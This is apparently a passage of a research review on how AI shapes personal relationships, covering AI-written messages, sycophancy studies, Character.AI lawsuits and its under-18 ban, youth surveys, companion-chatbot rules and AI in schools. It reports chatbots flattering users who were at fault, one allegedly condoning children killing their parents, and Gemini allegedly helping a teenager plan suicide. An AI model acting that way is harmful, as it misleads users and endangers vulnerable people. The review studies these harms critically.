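In the first study, participants imagined organising a neighbourhood event with a friend called John. The event went badly, and John sent a message that either apologised or blamed them. Half also saw a note that AI had helped to write parts of the message. All participants then rated, from 1 to 9, how likely a warm person would be to write this way, and how likely a cold person would be.

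The researchers divided the rating for a warm person by the sum of the ratings for a warm and a cold person. If someone gives an apology 8 for a warm person and 2 for a cold one, the score is 0.8, so the apology is good evidence that John is warm. If a label changes the ratings to 6 and 4, the score drops to 0.6. A score of 0.5 would mean that warm and cold people are equally likely to send the message, so it would not be evidence that John is either.

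The AI label made apologies weaker evidence that John was warm and blame weaker evidence that he was cold. The second study added messages of thanks and bragging. The label lowered ratings of the sender's warmth for thanks and apologies but not for blame and bragging. So recipients seem to become less sure what to infer about the sender from a message, rather than taking AI help as a sign of bad character. This hurts kind senders most because they had the most to gain from their messages.

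This may also explain an earlier result that seems to contradict the others. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) reports that believing AI had helped with a text did not change how people perceived its tone. But people can find a message warm and still doubt the sender's warmth.

### Recipients who suspect nothing

Participants in all of these studies of friends knew about the AI, but outside a laboratory people are rarely told whether a message involved it. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) gave 647 American adults an email from someone called Alex. The email was a thank-you from a close friend, a nanny's application, a cover letter or feedback from a colleague, and ChatGPT had drafted every version. The researchers told one group that Alex had written the email word by word, a second that Alex had generated all of it with a chatbot and changed nothing,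 and a third that either was possible. They told the fourth group nothing about AI.

Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity, trustworthiness and thoughtfulness. In the table, a score of 0 is the average across all the groups.

| What participants knew | Impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote the message | 0.39 |
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
| AI might have written it | 0.13 |
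| AI wrote all of it | −0.94 |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is 1.69 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. If scores follow a bell curve, then about 88% of the time, a random person who believed that Alex wrote the email would think better of Alex than a random person who knew that AI wrote it.

People who were told nothing about AI rated Alex as highly as those who were sure that Alex had written the email. Yet 46% of the participants had themselves used AI to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks. On average, they guessed that only 34% of their friends, relatives and close colleagues had ever done so, and 42% of Americans.

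Zhu and Molnar repeated the experiment seven months later with 654 people and new messages, including texts apologising for a cancelled dinner and an online dating profile. Dolan (2026) reports the same pattern in *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages*. People who knew about the AI thought the sender had spent less time and mental effort, and that the text reflected the sender's feelings less accurately. The judgments of mental effort and accuracy statistically accounted for the whole penalty. People who often used AI for their own messages were no more likely to suspect it in other people's, although Molnar's summary in The Conversation, *Most people do not realize when a personal message they receive*, reports that frequent AI users judged disclosed use slightly less harshly.

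The experiments probably overstate how easily AI-written messages fool friends. Alex was fictional, so participants had no earlier messages to compare with this one. Someone whose brother has sent misspelt texts for ten years would notice if he sent 230 polished words of gratitude. Both experiments are also fairly old for this subject; Zhu and Molnar ran the first in November 2024.

### If suspicion spreads

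For now, people face a heavy social penalty for using AI to write a personal message if they admit it, but usually none if they hide it. Molnar points out that this gives heavy users an advantage over people who write for themselves, and no reason to admit their AI use. However, people who pass off heartfelt AI-written messages as their own often feel guilty, according to New York Tech's *The Emotional Cost of AI-Written Messages* (2026), which summarises research by the marketing professor Colleen Kirk and others.

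The arrangement depends on recipients not suspecting AI. In Zhu and Molnar's simple model, a reader who is unsure should form an impression somewhere between the one for a human-written message and the one for an AI-written message, moving towards the lower one as AI seems more likely. The scores in the table run from 0.39 to −0.94, a range of 1.33 points. People who were unsure scored Alex 0.26 points below the top, so they judged Alex as though there were roughly a 19% chance that AI had written the email.

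In the same model, if readers thought that half of all such messages came from AI, the average impression would fall to about −0.28. Impressions of honest writers would fall as much as those of AI users, because readers can't tell the two groups apart. Hohenstein's data suggest that this assumption is realistic, since people's suspicions had little relation to whether their partners used AI.

The real decline might be less steep than the model predicts. Zhu and Molnar suggest that people may give a friend the benefit of the doubt because a false accusation is worse than being naive. People also guessed that those close to them used AI less than the general public did. So people may suspect close friends last, and would then be more shocked to discover that one had used AI.

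The penalty could also fade. If nearly everyone used AI for birthday messages, using it might reveal as little about a person as buying a printed card. Frequent users judge slightly less harshly, which is some evidence for this, but the difference is small and may only mean that people excuse what they do themselves.

If the penalty doesn't fade, people could switch to signs of affection that are harder to fake. Zhu and Molnar note that a handwritten apology is more credible than a text message because it takes more time and is harder to fake. A phone call or a visit would be more credible still, so distrust of text could lead some friends to see more of each other. That distrust would be worse for friends who live far apart and for people who find it hard to apologise face to face.

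### Apologies and breakup texts

Some people who use AI this way say they are not trying to avoid effort. For *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, Wang and Luppi (2026) collected 131 public posts, videos and articles about AI in romantic communication. Users often described AI as a translator. One wrote that "the feeling was already there" and that they only needed help finding words that wouldn't make things worse.

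Wang and Luppi use the term "articulation labor" for the work of putting a feeling into words that a partner can take in. They distinguish it from having the feeling, which nobody can do on another person's behalf. On this view, an AI-written apology can be sincere if the person who sends it is sorry. Claessens's participants judged such apologies more harshly, perhaps because they think struggling to find the words is part of being sorry.

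The two tasks are hard to separate completely, because a chatbot has to interpret the partner to work out how they will take a message. When one partner uses AI like this in secret, Wang and Luppi call the relationship a "covert triad", because it seems to have two members but a third party shapes what they tell each other. They exclude uses such as fixing spelling. A couple's therapist is also a third party, but both partners know about the therapist.

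Friends used to do much of this work. Wang and Luppi cite the philosopher Ellie Anderson's account of women who turn to their friends to decode men's terse messages and draft replies. If ChatGPT does this instead, the couple may argue less, but the friends lose a reason to call. This is displacement again, as with the requests for recipes and ideas in the ChatGPT break trial.

The posts are better evidence of how people use AI than of how often it hurts anyone. The researchers used search terms such as "boyfriend using AI to text me", which favour discoveries and disputes. Only 26 of the 131 items came from recipients, all of whom had found out. If most recipients suspect nothing, as Zhu and Molnar found, many others will have accepted an apology written by ChatGPT without knowing it, and so had no reason to post.

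### Asking AI what to do

Some people prefer to write the message themselves and ask AI only for advice on whether to apologise, what to bring up or how to begin. Researchers call this AI-guided communication. For *From Content to Strategy*, Wan and Hwang (2026) interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of whom were Chinese, who had used AI in this way.

Many turned to AI to avoid the drawbacks of asking people. One man said asking others for help embarrassed him, as though he owed them a favour. Another worried that people would lose patience if he repeated himself. Several thought their friends were too loyal to give useful advice. One woman, called Kelly in the study, said her female friends almost always took her side against a boyfriend, and she wanted an objective view.

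Participants reported that AI calmed them down before they replied, showed them other ways to see the situation and kept quarrels from escalating. Some felt they had become more empathetic and better at expressing themselves. Wan and Hwang think people may need AI less over time as they learn these skills. Other participants had begun to doubt themselves or feared losing what made them distinctive, and participants disagreed about whether the advice would help their relationships in the long run. In a one-week diary and interview study by Fu, Foell and colleagues, users of AI writing tools similarly reported more confidence and more precise language.

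Both studies looked at people who had chosen to use AI, and they rely on those users' own views of the results, which their partners may not share. It is also not obviously good to avoid owing a friend a favour. A friend who has listened to someone's troubles with a boyfriend has a reason to ask about them the next week, and may feel freer to share their own.

### Advice that takes the user's side

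Kelly's reason for asking AI is the most doubtful, because chatbots take people's side too. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often chatbots do this and how it affects people in a quarrel.

The researchers first gave 11,587 texts to 11 models, including GPT-4o, versions of Claude and Gemini, and open models from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. Some of the texts were ordinary requests for advice. Others described harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a former boss's signature onto a document. The remaining 2,000 came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts in which readers had blamed the writer.

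The models sided with the blamed writers in 51% of cases on average. The Decoder describes a post by someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The most popular human reply said that visitors should take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o praised the writer's intention to clean up. For the harmful acts, the average was 47%.

For ordinary advice, people endorsed what the writer had done or planned 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. This appears to mean 48 percentage points, which would put the models near 87%, because Cheng and colleagues describe it as a difference from the 39%. The rate counts only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. The typical model gave such a reply to about 885 of 3,027 ordinary-advice questions, so it usually took no clear position.

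Reddit is also a harsh standard. The human rate for the disputes was 0% because the researchers selected disputes with that result, and the voters were strangers with no reason to be kind. Kelly's friends might well have backed her more than half the time if she had told them the same story. The findings don't show that AI is more partial than a friend. But most people know that their friends are on their side, and Cheng's participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

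### Less willing to make up

Cheng's team then ran three preregistered experiments, with 2,405 Americans in total. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either backed them or agreed with the Reddit readers. In the last experiment, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot set up either to affirm what they had done or to disapprove of it.

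All the participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows how much the flattering version changed these ratings compared with the critical one.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, reply in a warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
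| Imagined dispute, reply credited to a person or to AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for real disputes, which are the best guide to everyday life, but half a point is still a considerable change after one short conversation. In the imagined disputes, participants also wrote to the other person. Of those who had read the critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering one.

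Neither a warm, human style nor the source the researchers named changed these results. Participants trusted a reply more and rated it better when they thought a person had written it, but flattery affected their view of the dispute just as much when they thought it came from AI. So the label effect lowers people's opinion of AI advice without making them less influenced by its flattery.

People also preferred the flattering versions. They rated the replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would come back with similar questions. Companies that train chatbots on users' ratings therefore have little commercial reason to remove the flattery.

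The main weakness of the experiments is the lack of a neutral version. They compare a chatbot that approves with one that disapproves, so they can't show whether flattery made people feel more justified or criticism made them feel less so. Cheng and colleagues say they tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. Ibrahim's team used a neutral chatbot in their trial of sycophancy, and found that one conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make people blame the other party more. The two results may be compatible, because someone can feel more justified without blaming the other person more.

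In the real disputes, the researchers also could not tell who was at fault. Someone whose partner regularly belittles them may be right to feel wronged, and a chatbot that persuades them to apologise has not helped. Willingness to repair is a good outcome only on average, and only if most people in most quarrels are too sure they are right. Participants gave their ratings minutes after the conversation, so nobody knows how many went on to apologise.

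The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may flatter less. But the explanation Cheng's team suggests for the effect would still apply to any chatbot given only one side of a quarrel. In an exploratory analysis, the flattering replies were much less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

### Help that includes the other person

There is some evidence that AI can improve relations between people when it takes the other side into account. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026) put 711 Americans into online chat rooms in groups of three or four to discuss a controversial political topic. Participants talked for four rounds of three minutes and could move to another room. In experiments like this, people tend to move towards those who agree with them.

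Some participants received AI suggestions for messages that expressed only their own opinion, while others received suggestions that also considered the views of the rest of the group. The rooms stayed about as divided by opinion as before with the first kind of suggestion. With the second kind, the rooms became more mixed and the conversation became more positive, even though many participants used few or none of the suggestions.

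The researchers also tried telling people to communicate in this considerate way without AI, but this had no detectable effect on who talked to whom. People often find it hard to be receptive during a disagreement, and a suggested sentence may help more than a general instruction. However, the researchers ran this experiment separately in May 2026, nearly a year after the main one, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

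Huq and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier experiment in which pairs of people discussed politics. An AI system offered to rephrase messages so that they restated the other person's view, acknowledged it and were more polite. Partners rated these conversations as better, although participants' political positions did not change systematically.

These conversations were between strangers who would never meet again. They had no shared history to misread, and they could leave if they were annoyed. A couple arguing about money can't leave as easily, and each partner may be asking a chatbot separately. Suppose a woman tells ChatGPT that her husband never consults her about spending, and he tells it that she refuses to discuss money. To take the other spouse into account, the chatbot would have to guess their side of the story from what its user chose to type.

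Partners could avoid this by using AI together and each giving it their account of the disagreement, much as they would with a therapist. Wang and Luppi found some people who use it openly with their partners, but public posts can't show whether these couples make up sooner.

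## Teenagers, Character.AI and the limits on minors

Most participants in these studies were adults, but much of the public argument about AI companions concerns teenagers, particularly those who use Character.AI. The platform dates from 2021, and its users create most of its chatbots (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). A user writes a name, a greeting and a description for a character, such as a sarcastic vampire who has just joined the user's school, and a language model plays that character. Other people can then start their own chats with it. A user who dislikes a reply can swipe to get a different one. About 3.5 million people visited the site each day in 2024 (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026, *Disrupted Companionship*).

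In its bankruptcy filings the company calls itself an AI entertainment platform, and many teenagers do treat it as interactive fiction. Others want somewhere to talk without being judged. KEYT's *Young people turn to AI to be 'their real, unfiltered selves'* reports that a high school girl told Alison Lee, a researcher at the nonprofit The Rithm Project, that nobody dances at prom any more because someone will film it and the whole school will see. Teenagers talking to a chatbot don't have classmates watching them. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that advises parents on technology, and the Center for Digital Thriving quote another young person who said, "That robot makes me feel important."

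### The family lawsuits

In October 2024, Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after months of intimate conversations with the site's chatbots. Garcia alleged that these conversations caused his death. She also alleged that they displaced other parts of his life, as he gave up basketball and spent more and more time alone in his room.

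Two Texas families sued that December, alleging that when a 17-year-old complained to a chatbot about his parents limiting his screen time, it replied that it could understand why some children kill their parents. This is an extreme case of a pattern Cheng and colleagues measured in disputes between people, in which a chatbot that hears only one side takes that side.

CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) mentions multiple suits by families who say their teenagers died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Dupré reports that the case was settled, and by January 2026 Character.AI and Google had also agreed to settle with families in Texas, Colorado and New York, so no jury weighed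 the evidence in these cases.

The lawsuits are weak evidence about how often companions harm teenagers, because they involve a few families among millions of users. They also can't easily establish cause, since depression may lead a boy both to withdraw from his friends and to spend his nights with a chatbot. But the transcripts can show how a chatbot responds to a child in danger, which surveys can't, and a product can be unsafe even if it was not the main cause of a death.

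Makers of general-purpose assistants face similar claims. Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026) reports on a suit alleging that Google's Gemini helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blames "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It would probably have struggled even without the lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which draws on 404 Media's reporting of the chief executive's declaration, reports that the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month.

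### Closing the chats to under-18s

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by late November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day. After that, teenagers could still use the characters to make videos and stories.

The company presented the change as a safety measure, and it probably did protect some children. It also ended, with about a month's notice, relationships that some children cared about. Research cited by Do and colleagues found that the loss was highly distressing for some users.

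Their own study is the broadest evidence on how people react to losing a companion. The researchers found 30 occasions since November 2022, across 19 platforms, when a company had removed, restricted or changed a companion that people were already attached to. These included Character.AI's ban and OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025. They used software to score posts and comments on each platform's Reddit forum for six kinds of expression, such as anxiety, loneliness and grief. They estimated what people would have written without each change, using posts from before it and posts from unrelated forums. The difference between this estimate and the actual posts is the apparent effect.

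Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the changes. Loneliness and depression did not rise reliably overall, but they rose more when a change removed more of what people used to keep up the relationship, such as the ability to chat. Ending open-ended chat is an extreme case of such a change. Reactions were also worse on several measures when companies gave users less help with the change, such as a way to export their conversations.

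The study probably exaggerates the average effect because of how the researchers chose the events. Unless a change cut off access completely, they included it only if there was documented evidence that users had reacted badly, which excluded changes that users accepted quietly. The people who post in a forum also change after an upsetting announcement, since those who are angry or grieving have more reason to write. The study therefore shows that distress rises in forums, but not necessarily in the typical user. Reddit posts don't include their writers' ages, so the results for Character.AI's forum mix teenagers with adults.

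It is harder to tell what the barred teenagers did next, and the best clue comes from adults. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, the researcher Banks collected responses from 58 users. Do and colleagues report that most of them experienced the shutdown as a serious loss, often describing it as a death, and tried to recreate their companion on another platform. If teenagers did the same, the ban moved many of these relationships to other apps, including general-purpose assistants and smaller companion apps with fewer safeguards. Some will have lied about their age. Others may have gone back to their friends, as the displacement hypothesis predicts, or lost a source of comfort without gaining anything.

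Researchers could have used the ban to answer this question by comparing the friendships of users just under 18 with those of users just over 18. The two groups are otherwise much alike, but only the younger one lost access, so the comparison would have been close to a randomised trial. It would have required the company's records and enough users who had given their real age.

Teenagers also stand to lose their accounts in Character.AI's bankruptcy. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names a buyer that bid more than $32 million and plans to keep the platform running. A court is due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8. Adults will keep their characters and chat histories, but the new owner will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. This protects children's privacy, but a teenager who turns 18 next year may find that their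 old conversations are gone.

### How many young people use AI as a friend

In November 2026, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published the largest of the recent surveys of young people. It covered 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and ran from May 28 to August 21, according to the Russian news report *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт* (Antipov, 2026). *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship.

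Only about 7% of the sample had no strong friendship in person. Even if all of them were among the 33% who used AI as a companion, the other 26 percentage points, or nearly 80% of young people with an AI companion, would have a close friend they see in person. So having nobody else can't be why most of them use AI, though it may still take up some of the time they would have spent with that friend.

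In Gallup's survey, teenagers who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the researchers warn that they can't tell whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both. Folk and Dunn's year-long panel of adults found more evidence that lonely people turn to AI than that AI affects their social lives, and a single survey of teenagers can't add much to that.

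Gallup also looked at what else is associated with having no friendships at all, in person, online or with AI. Having no trusted adult outside the family stood out, and the link remained after the researchers adjusted for country, age, gender and the quality of the relationship with parents. For many teenagers, that adult is a teacher or a coach. The survey doesn't show that having such an adult leads to friendships, since an outgoing child may bond easily with both classmates and teachers. But the result suggests that the lack of an adult to rely on deserves at least as much attention as chatbots.

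Although the debate is about minors, five of the eight ages in the sample are 18 or above, so most participants were legally adults if the ages were evenly spread.

For *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in spring 2025. Nearly half of them used AI companions as a tool, and 33% used them for social interaction and relationships, including friendship, emotional support, role-play and romance. The 33% figure measures use, not preference, although Fox News reported that a third of American teenagers prefer chatting with AI companions to having real friends. In the same survey, 80% of the teenagers who used companions said they spent more time with real friends than with AI. However, a third of users had chosen to talk to AI instead of a person about something important or serious. This is closer to what displacement would look like, since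 a teenager may see her friends just as often but tell them less.

A survey by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, had similar results. According to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026), more than a third of adolescents and young adults in 11 countries had an AI companion, and most of those found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. Many teenagers would probably find a diary easier to confide in too, and the comparison is only with some friends or relatives, when most people have a relative they would rather not confide in.

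Teenagers' AI habits differ a great deal between countries. For *How Teens in the U.S., Brazil, and France Use AI Chatbots*, Digital Wellness Lab surveyed nearly 2,850 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in late 2025. Brazilian teenagers used AI most often and were the most positive about it, while French teenagers were the most sceptical and used it least in daily life. American teenagers fell between the two but worried more about what AI would do to society. Boys and daily users used AI in more personal, social and emotional ways.

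The Gallup survey found similar variation between countries. Almost 40% of young Brazilians used AI daily, compared with 20% in the United States, Britain and Canada. Nearly half of Australians with an AI companion rated the relationship as high quality, against 12% in Poland. Results from American teenagers, who dominate the lawsuits and the press coverage, may therefore be a poor guide to teenagers elsewhere.

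### Does friendship have to be learned from friends?

The developmental argument against AI companions for minors is that teenagers don't learn from them what they learn from friends. If a fourteen-year-old tells a classmate her best friend's secret, the friend may find out and stop speaking to her. She then has to work out why it hurt her friend, decide whether to apologise, accept that the apology might fail, and behave differently to regain her friend's trust. She learns that a friendship can survive a quarrel and what it takes to repair it. The psychiatrist Harry Stack Sullivan argued in the 1950s that close friendships just before adolescence first teach children to care about someone else's needs as much as their own.

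A teenager can't learn how to repair a friendship after a quarrel from a Character.AI chatbot. It has no secrets for her to betray and doesn't stop speaking to her, and if a reply annoys her, she can swipe for a different one. The worry is that teenagers who spend formative years with chatbots will find real friends unreasonable and give up on them sooner. This argument is stronger for minors than for adults, who have usually been through many quarrels before downloading a companion app.

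The reply is that some teenagers are too shy or afraid of embarrassment to get as far as a quarrel. Without AI, they may get no practice at all. A boy can try out a joke, or an invitation to the cinema, on an AI character that won't post it online, and then say it to a real person.

Each side has some evidence, almost all of it indirect. In Cheng's experiments, flattering chatbots left adults less willing to repair a quarrel than critical ones did, and repair is the skill at issue in the developmental argument. But a change in attitude after one conversation is very different from a failure to develop that skill.

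On the other side, people in Dunn's experiment who rehearsed a difficult conversation with AI were more likely to have it. In the Common Sense Media survey, 39% of the teenagers who used companions said they had applied something they practised with AI in real life, most often how to start a conversation. That is the most direct evidence from minors, but it relies on teenagers' own judgement of where they learned a skill. Starting a conversation is also easier than apologising or forgiving, and the survey provides little evidence on whether AI helps with those.

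Both arguments could be right about different teenagers. Practice helps only if teenagers have someone to use it with, and by Gallup's figures most young people with an AI companion have a friend. The teenagers at most risk would be those who have no friends and find the chatbot comfortable enough to stop looking for any. They are a small group, so effects on them would barely change an average over all teenagers.

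The trials that might settle this left minors out. Fang's and Kirk's month-long experiments recruited only adults, as did *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* and both of Zhang's surveys of Character.AI users. Li's trial with first-year university students came closest to including minors. The gap is understandable, since few parents or ethics boards would let researchers assign a lonely 14-year-old to an AI companion for a month to see whether it does harm.

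A panel study would raise fewer objections, and researchers can measure friendship better in schools than through questionnaires given to adults. They can ask every pupil in a year group to name their friends, then count the friendships that both sides name. If they did this each term and also asked about AI use, they could see whether heavy users lose mutual friends, without relying on those users' own accounts of their social lives.

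### Rules on companion chatbots

Lawmakers and regulators have not waited for such evidence, and their approaches differ. California's Senate Bill 243 took effect in January 2026. China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in the US Senate in October 2025. The table gives each measure's provisions on minors, dependence and referral to people.

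| | California, Senate Bill 243 | China, draft of December 2025 | US Senate, GUARD Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | Reminder at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human; measures against sexual content | Guardian's consent for emotional companionship; a special mode for minors; guardians can limit time and block characters | No AI companions for under-18s; companies must check ages |
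| Dependence | No specific duty | Companies must watch for dependence and step in; reminder after two hours of continuous use | No specific duty |
| Referral to people | Users who express suicidal thoughts get details of a crisis service | A human takes over the chat if a user mentions suicide, and contacts a guardian or emergency contact | Chatbots must tell users to consult a licensed professional for psychological help |

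California's law is the mildest. An early version would also have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, which keep people coming back to slot machines, but legislators removed that provision. On the day Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, he vetoed a stricter one because he thought it might amount to a ban on minors using such products. The GUARD Act would require the whole industry to do roughly what Character.AI had already decided to do.

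The Chinese draft is the only one of the three that deals directly with human bonds. It forbids companies to design products with the goal of replacing social interaction or encouraging dependence. This would be difficult to enforce, because a company can always say that its goal was to entertain. The draft also requires a human to take over in a crisis. That rule is more concrete but also the most expensive, because it would require trained staff at all hours. Companies would also have to read private conversations closely enough to know when to step in.

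There is little evidence that any of these measures works. A reminder that a chatbot isn't human, for example, tells most users little because they already know it. Kleinert's participants grew closer to their partner even when they knew it was an AI. Chats on Character.AI already carried a line saying that everything the characters said was made up, and that did not protect Setzer.

Time limits and break reminders would miss most users. Nobody in Fang's trial averaged close to three hours a day, although the participants were paid adults. A reminder after three hours would reach only unusually heavy users, who may be the right people to reach but may also be the most likely to dismiss it. A teenager who talks to a chatbot for 40 minutes every night about things she used to tell her sister would never get the reminder.

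Age limits are likely to do more. Before introducing one, a company could follow the advice of Do and colleagues, who suggest scoring a change like this on how much of the relationship it ends, how vulnerable the users are, how well the company has explained it and how much help it offers. They also cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people felt less loss when they were warned that an AI interaction would end, especially if they were more attached. An age limit could therefore come with several weeks' notice, a way to save conversations, and the name of a person to talk to. According to Bot Mutiny, state attorneys general have asked the bankruptcy court to make sure that any sale of Character.AI deals with child safety and age checks, so some of these measures may become conditions of the sale.

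Under the California law, companies must start reporting to the state in July 2027 how often they referred users to a crisis service. The reports will not show how many teenagers called the service or told a parent.

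## Schools that use AI heavily: ties between students and teachers

Gallup's survey linked having no friendships to lacking a trusted adult outside the family, such as a teacher. Students now also encounter AI at school, where teachers use it to plan lessons, mark work and run activities, so it could change relationships with teachers even for students who never use a companion app.

The most detailed figures come from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil rights and technology nonprofit. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports the center's online surveys of 1,030 students in grades 9 to 12 (roughly ages 14 to 18), 806 teachers and 1,018 parents. The surveys ran from June to August 2025 and asked about the school year that had just ended. The researchers set quotas and weighted the answers to match the national population.

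Half of the students agreed that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teacher. Laird's team also counted the ways each student said their school used AI and divided the students into three groups of about 340.

| Students who agreed | School uses AI in 0–1 ways | 2–3 ways | 4–6 ways | All students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI in class makes me feel less connected to my teacher | 46% | 48% | 56% | 50% |
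| When I don't understand something, I would rather work with AI than a teacher | 25% | 38% | 52% | 38% |
| I or a friend used AI as a friend or companion | 23% | 38% | 63% | 42% |
| I or a friend had a romantic relationship with AI | 9% | 16% | 32% | 19% |

The link between school use and feeling less connected is fairly weak. The heaviest and lightest groups differ by 10 points, with a margin of error of about 7.5 points, and the two lighter groups barely differ from each other. Oddly, 46% of the lightest group agreed, though many of them must have used AI very little in class. Some were probably giving their opinion of the idea rather than describing their own lessons.

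The preference for AI over a teacher rises much more steeply, which suggests that students are taking questions to AI that they would otherwise have asked a teacher. But some of these students might otherwise have asked nobody, especially in a large class.

The questions about companionship and romance ask about "you or a friend", so the share of students who say yes can be much higher than the share who have used AI in these ways themselves. Suppose one student in ten used AI as a companion, and each student answered for herself and four friends. If the users were spread at random among groups of friends, about 41% of students would say yes, which is almost what Laird's team found. By the same arithmetic, 19% would say yes to the romance question if only about 4% of students had had such a relationship. The true shares could be higher, because students don't know everything their friends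 do.

The survey's only findings on friendships between students were about adults' worries. Half of the parents and 47% of the teachers worried that regular conversations with AI would replace students' relationships with their peers. Slightly more teachers (53%) worried about students' relationships with school staff.

### Does school use cause the distance?

The figures rise with school use, so they look like a dose effect, in which more exposure produces a larger response. School use could also plausibly lead to companionship, since 31% of the students who talked to AI for personal reasons did so on a device or program that their school had provided.

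Laird and colleagues title one chapter "Interactions with AI Affect Real-Life Relationships". Vilcarino and Langreo (2025) go further in *Rising Use of AI in Schools Comes With Big Downsides for Students* and write that AI is hurting students' ability to form meaningful relationships with teachers. But Laird calls the links correlations in Michigan Public's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship* (2025), and at least two explanations besides an effect of AI fit them.

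Schools and students differ in ways that affect both AI use and relationships. A school that can't fill its teaching posts may buy more AI tools, and its students may feel distant from their teachers because the teachers keep leaving. Among students with a formal support plan for a disability, 57% felt that AI in class distanced them from their teacher, compared with 46% of other students. Students with a plan also talked to AI more often. If they also attend classes that use more AI, they would raise the share of students who feel distant where AI use is heavy, even if AI had no effect on them.

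The other explanation is that some students notice AI more. Laird's survey recorded how many uses each student reported, not how much AI each school used. A student who is interested in AI will spot more of it in lessons and probably has friends who talk to chatbots. The survey's figures on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings, support this. In the group reporting the fewest uses, 16% had heard of a deepfake of someone connected with their school, compared with 61% in the group reporting the most. Marking software or an AI lesson planner is unlikely to have caused that difference.

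A school district about to introduce AI tools could test all three explanations by randomly choosing which schools get them first. Researchers would measure use from the software's logs and, without mentioning AI, ask students before the rollout and a year later how close they feel to their teachers. If closeness fell more in the schools that started early, AI would be the cause. If it didn't, researchers could compare students within the same school. Students who report more AI use than their classmates, even though the logs show the same amount for everyone, notice it more. If they also feel more distant from their teachers, noticing would explain the pattern. Otherwise, differences between schools would be the likelier explanation.

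### The Brookings premortem

The Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, published a broader study, *A New Direction for Students in an AI World*, in January 2026. Burns, Winthrop and colleagues used a method called a premortem. As Brookings explains it, a team imagines that it is 2035 and the project has failed, lists possible reasons, and works out what people could do now to prevent that failure.

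The team reviewed more than 400 articles and studies and heard from about 500 people in 50 countries. It interviewed more than 200 students, parents and educators and held focus groups with experts. Twenty-one education leaders and AI specialists took part in a Delphi panel, a structured way of finding where experts agree.

Burns and colleagues conclude that the risks of generative AI in children's education currently outweigh its benefits. They reason that the risks differ in kind from benefits such as saved time and lessons adapted to each student, because the risks affect abilities that children need to gain anything from AI, such as thinking for themselves and trusting their teachers.

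This is a reasonable argument, but a premortem can't establish the balance of risks and benefits. Participants are asked to imagine failure, so they will produce a long list of risks whether or not those risks are likely. Penuel (2026), writing in the National Education Policy Center's *NEPC Review*, praised the breadth of the Brookings report but found that it did not weigh evidence systematically. The center's summary of the review, *Cautionary Brookings Report Attempts to Weigh Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI* (2026), adds that readers could draw different conclusions as a result. A risk on the list may be based on a teacher's remark in an interview or on a controlled experiment, and readers can't easily tell which.

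Burns and colleagues concede that educators have little rigorous long-term evidence on what AI does to learning or well-being, according to Piedmont Exedra's *4 takeaways from new report on AI's risks in education*.

Rebecca Winthrop, one of the researchers, told Education Week (2026) that the AI companions children use outside school flatter them so constantly that they may become unable to take feedback, which she considers central to learning. Ibrahim's trial of sycophantic chatbots makes this plausible, since adults who used one were less satisfied with their real-life interactions than those who used a neutral one. But the trial did not include children or test how people respond to criticism.

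### Who did the work?

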